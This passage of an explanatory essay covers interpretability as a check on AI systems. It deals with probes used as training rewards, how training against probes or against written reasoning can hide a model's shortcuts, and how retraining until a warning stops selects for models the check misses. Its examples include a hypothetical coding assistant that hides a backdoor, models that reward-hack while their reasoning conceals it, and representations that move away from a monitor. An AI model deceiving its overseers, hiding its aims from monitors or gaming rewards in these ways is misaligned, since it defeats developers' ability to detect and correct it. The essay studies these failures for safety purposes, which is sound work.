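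Besides the errors in current tools and feature names, Nanda points out that nobody has a full account of what a network is doing to measure progress against. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and partly learned patterns alongside their cleaner structure. The hardest task is to prove that something is absent. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be evidence of deception, but an investigator who found none would need to know how much of the network they had understood, and whether 99% was enough, before ruling deception out. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools miss them.

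Nanda does not recommend abandoning the work. Probes that need little compute could serve as a first check that triggers checks that need more, and an unreliable method is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the others. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says more bluntly that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Nanda doubted this was feasible and added that a feature's exact numerical values could carry information not reflected in its name. Another reader noted that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models they cover.

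Another reply is that companies train hard on what their models say, so a real product's words may reveal much less than those of a research model that has had little such training. The product's internals might then be a more faithful source than its words. Nanda agreed with this in principle but thought that some behavioural tests could still work despite the training. The auditing games can't settle the question, but AuditBench provides weak evidence against the reply, because stronger training in denial also made the tools that examine a model's internals less effective.

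The evidence so far supports Nanda's view on whether the tool can show that an objective is absent. With a 15% success rate on a planted objective, finding nothing cannot justify releasing a system, though finding something can justify a closer look.

### Evidence that other people will accept

Even if the tools worked and the assistant's activations showed that it had planned a backdoor, the investigators would still have to persuade the people who could delay the release. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that they would probably fail unless they could also point to behaviour that many people understand. Pausing a valuable system is expensive, and "our probe fires suspiciously" gives a sceptical executive little to examine. Excellent theoretical and experimental support for the method might not be enough to persuade them.

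The auditing games avoid this difficulty because the people marking the reports already know the answer. They also show how an internal reading can lead to public evidence. The feature that the first team found led to a list of 52 errors, which anyone could check by asking the model for a recipe. With the assistant, a reading might point to one function in a million lines of code. If the investigators then broke into the program through that function, everyone could see that the backdoor was real without trusting the investigators' tools. The investigators would still have to show that the assistant had put it there on purpose. Redwood Research allows that internal evidence could help with this by supporting one interpretation of the behaviour over another.

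The essay also concedes that decoded reasoning might persuade people if it predicted what the system did. It grants that staff who believed a reading could tighten their own precautions without convincing anyone else, and that a company could commit in advance to act on a certain result. One reader took the argument as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their findings better. Companies already use such readings internally, as Anthropic did with natural language autoencoders before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. But Karvonen and colleagues observe that published assessments usually hedge about how far to trust the readings.

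The argument has its worst consequence for superhuman systems. If people can't understand why an action is harmful even after a careful explanation, there may be no behavioural evidence that would convince them before the harm occurs. An advance commitment by the developer might then be the only way for an interpretability finding to stop a release. The developer would have to make that commitment knowing the tool's success rate only on models with planted objectives.

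## Using internal readings as a training reward

Investigators usually read a policy's internals after training to find out what it learned, but developers can also use such readings as the reward during training. If a model's activations contain information about whether a claim is true, a probe can turn that information into a score for reinforcement learning. In 2026, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used this method, which they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards, to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a language model presents as fact).

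### Keep, retract or correct

The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Prasad and colleagues had it write long answers to questions about biology, law, history and other subjects. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and searched the web to decide whether each was supported. The researchers then trained two probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini. One finds where each claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.

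When that probability is high, the policy sees the claim again in a separate conversation. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response to match. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's grades, score the result. One judges retractions and the other judges corrections, which have to replace the mistake with a specific claim that is true. The reward is a product:

$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score}$$

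The original Gemma scores the response's text for legibility and relevance. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a response that scores 0.9 for legibility, 1.0 for relevance and 0.7 on the probe receives a reward of 0.63. An unreadable response receives almost no reward, however high its probe score. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers adjusted the reward to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40. Without this adjustment, the policy might have learned to retract everything.

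### Where the 58% comes from

The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma. Out of every 100 hallucinations by the original, the trained policy avoided 10 without help. It avoided another 35 because the system inserted its retractions and corrections into the answer as it was being written, which made the policy more careful for the rest of the answer. The other 13 were claims that the policy successfully retracted or corrected.

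Only the first 10 would remain if a developer released the policy without the probes. The 58% also depends on sampling 32 responses to each doubtful claim and using the probes to pick the best. When the researchers kept the corrections out of the answer as the model wrote it, the reduction was 31%. Gemma without this training, but with the probes and inserted corrections, achieved about the same reduction. So roughly half of the 58% could be achieved without using the probes as a training reward.

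The policy made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less. But the probes caught only 56% of its hallucinations, and of those, the system corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Gemini also graded the final results with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels, so a systematic error in its fact-checking could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

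### A cheaper judge or a better one

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a reward probe on 3,766 labels that cost only $2.43 in total.

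The probes cost less to run than Gemini, but they may miss errors that Gemini would catch. They learned to predict Gemini's verdicts, and Gemini could look things up, whereas Gemma's activations reflect only what it learned in training and the text in its context. If Gemma had picked up a common misconception during pretraining, the probe would probably fail to flag it.

The probes were better at choosing responses than the ratings Gemma wrote when asked. When the researchers drew 256 responses to each hallucination from the original model, choosing by probe raised the success rate by nearly 15 percentage points over choosing by those ratings. Gemma's activations therefore contained judgements that it could not express well in words. A superhuman system might have much more knowledge of this kind, and a probe trained on cases that people can check might reveal it in cases they can't.

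The hallucination experiment doesn't test that possibility, because Gemini could check the claims. The probe would also face the translator problem, since it might learn "a reviewer would find no fault with this code" instead of "this code is secure". Prasad and colleagues argue that a simple probe can fit a set of labels in fewer ways than a large reward model can, which should reduce the ambiguity. But if the network represents both ideas as directions in its activations, a simple probe can learn either one.

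A probe that does well on labelled examples may not make a good reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used probes to reward a model for writing useful training tasks and found that a probe's accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict whether the training would succeed.

### Changing the reading without changing the aim

The main objection is that training on a reading can make it unreliable as evidence. If developers penalise the coding assistant whenever a probe for "hiding a flaw" responds, the assistant might stop hiding flaws, or its activations might come to represent hiding a flaw along a different direction that the probe doesn't read. The penalty disappears in both cases, but in the second the assistant still aims to hide flaws, and the developers have lost the tool that would have revealed this. An over-optimised reward model also produces bad answers, but it doesn't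 damage the investigators' other tools.

The assistant wouldn't need to intend any of this. Some critics conclude that developers should never train on interpretability signals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) attributes this position to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and disputes it.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later study from Goodfire, separate two ways in which training can lower a probe's penalty. In simplified form, the gradient of the average penalty is

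$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[c] = \mathbb{E}\big[c\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla c\big]$$

where $c$ is the penalty for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes that answer, and $\nabla$ is the rate of change as the policy's weights change. The first term changes which answers the policy writes. The second changes how the probe reads an answer that stays the same word for word, and it is the more direct route to a misleading reading. Developers can remove it by treating the probe's score as a fixed number during each update.

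*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested what happens when training adjusts the activations directly. One of its models was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that no longer refused harmful requests. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the activations soon moved to the side the probe classed as harmless, but the model kept giving harmful answers. When they updated it after every training step, the answers became much less harmful, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before.

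The model's new behaviour was odd, though. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it treated "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The recipe was harmless, but most developers would have wanted a refusal.

### What a frozen copy protects

Goodfire answers the objection by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The policy generates a response, the copy processes it, and the probes score the copy's activations. Because the copy never changes, a given text always gets the same score, and the policy can raise its reward only by generating different text. The table compares this with the two methods that take readings from the model being trained.

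| Source of the reward | How training can raise it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe on the changing model | Shift the model's activations | Harmful answers stayed common |
| Updated probe on the changing model | Shift them in ways that the next update doesn't undo | Harmful answers fell, and a new probe still worked |
| Fixed probe on a frozen copy | Write different text | Hallucinations fell, and the original probes still worked |

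To test the last result, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations and used them to pick the best of 32 responses. The success rates were almost the same as with the frozen copy, though they come from a single training run. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* reports that the approach held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. On harmful requests, Fel and colleagues found that rewards from a frozen copy made the model less harmful than updated probes did at the same level of usefulness, and left its harmfulness easier to monitor.

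The policy can still find text that the frozen copy misreads. In the hallucination experiment, learning to correct claims was apparently easier than fooling the probes, but Prasad and colleagues accept that this could change with further optimisation. A much more capable policy would be more likely to fool the probes, because the copy has only the knowledge the policy had before training.

A more basic limit on inferring what the policy is pursuing is that the copy receives only the policy's text, not its reasons for writing it. If the coding assistant left a flaw in the password function on purpose, that aim would be represented, if anywhere, in the assistant's own activations as it wrote. The copy would process only the finished function and might not detect the flaw. Running the probes on a copy keeps the policy from tampering with the reading, but it also makes the reading a judgement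 of the text, much like an ordinary reward model's.

### When a probe stops responding

If a probe stops detecting something after training, the policy may have improved, or the information may have moved to where the probe doesn't detect it. Fel and colleagues studied this in an image model that classified birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In the training pictures, the background always matched the type of bird, so the model could succeed by looking at the background alone. In some versions of the experiment, penalising the model's use of the background moved the background information to a new direction, where a newly trained linear probe could find it. In others, the information disappeared from the layer altogether.

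The background could also survive in a form that no linear probe can read. After the researchers applied a standard method for erasing a concept at one layer, the original linear probe scored 0.44 and a new one 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. A non-linear probe still scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear probes could read the background again.

Fel and colleagues therefore recommend checking with progressively less constrained monitors: the original probe, a new linear probe, a non-linear probe, a probe on another layer, and finally a separate model. But training new probes requires labelled examples, which nobody could supply for flaws that reviewers always miss.

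Probes also degrade when nobody trains against them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through ordinary reinforcement learning on code. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when training teaches a model to bluff, a fixed probe still ranked problems well after ten runs had collapsed, with ranking scores of 0.92 to 0.99. But its original cutoff no longer worked, because it classed any problem with an output above zero as solvable, and by then even the unsolvable problems averaged between +2 and +13. To find out whether a reward has damaged a probe, developers would need a comparison run trained without that reward.

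### Google's accidental penalty

Google has results from such a comparison for written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Google had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to that text. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the outcome as a reason why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

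If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

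This was one small run, separate from any production model. Written reasoning can also become misleading for other reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a general KL penalty led models to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem properly. Words are probably also easier to change than activations, because a policy that sometimes leaves out an incriminating sentence can be rewarded for doing so.

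A frozen copy wouldn't have prevented Google's result, because if the copy scored the policy's written reasoning, the policy could still get a higher reward by leaving the shortcut out of that reasoning. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a frozen copy in nearly this way, to discourage reasoning that is only for show. Its probe was accurate on the original model's reasoning, but one of the study's measures of success counts the steps that the same probe flags. That measure would improve if the reasoning became more sincere, but also if the reasoning stayed insincere and changed in ways that the probe doesn't flag.

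### What to train on and what to keep for checking

Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so testing can use slower methods, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the network. Goodfire calls this solution hypothetical and notes that tools based on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts may fail together. Testing with a different probe would therefore offer less protection than testing with a different kind of method.

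Developers could reasonably train on internal readings of factual accuracy or known security flaws, because they can check a sample of the results by other means. Readings of whether the assistant is hiding something or thinking about its grader are better kept for checking, because if training made one of those readings unreliable, developers might have no other way to tell. Written reasoning may not be a dependable backup, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

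Another option is to train a model not to act on a concept while leaving it free to represent it. Fel and colleagues penalise

$$\left(\nabla s(z) \cdot v\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the score behind a decision, $z$ is the activations and $v$ is the concept's direction. If moving the activations one unit toward "the grader will like this" raised the assistant's preference for one password function by 0.5, the penalty would be 0.25. It would be zero if the preference didn't change, however clearly the assistant represented the grader. In a test on language models, a variant of this penalty largely prevented training from making them more sycophantic. The original probe's score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly. The bird experiments were less reassuring, because at the model's last layer the most accurate versions of the penalty reduced the original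 probe almost to guessing.

Developers can also make a check less reliable without putting it in the reward. When a held-back reading gives a warning, they will want to fix the model and try again. The reading is useful for tracing the problem to its cause, such as faulty training examples, but retraining with small changes until the warning stops selects for models that the check misses. Suppose training always produces the unwanted aim and the check catches it 90% of the time, independently for each version. A developer who trained ten versions would then have about a 65% chance of getting at least one that passed.
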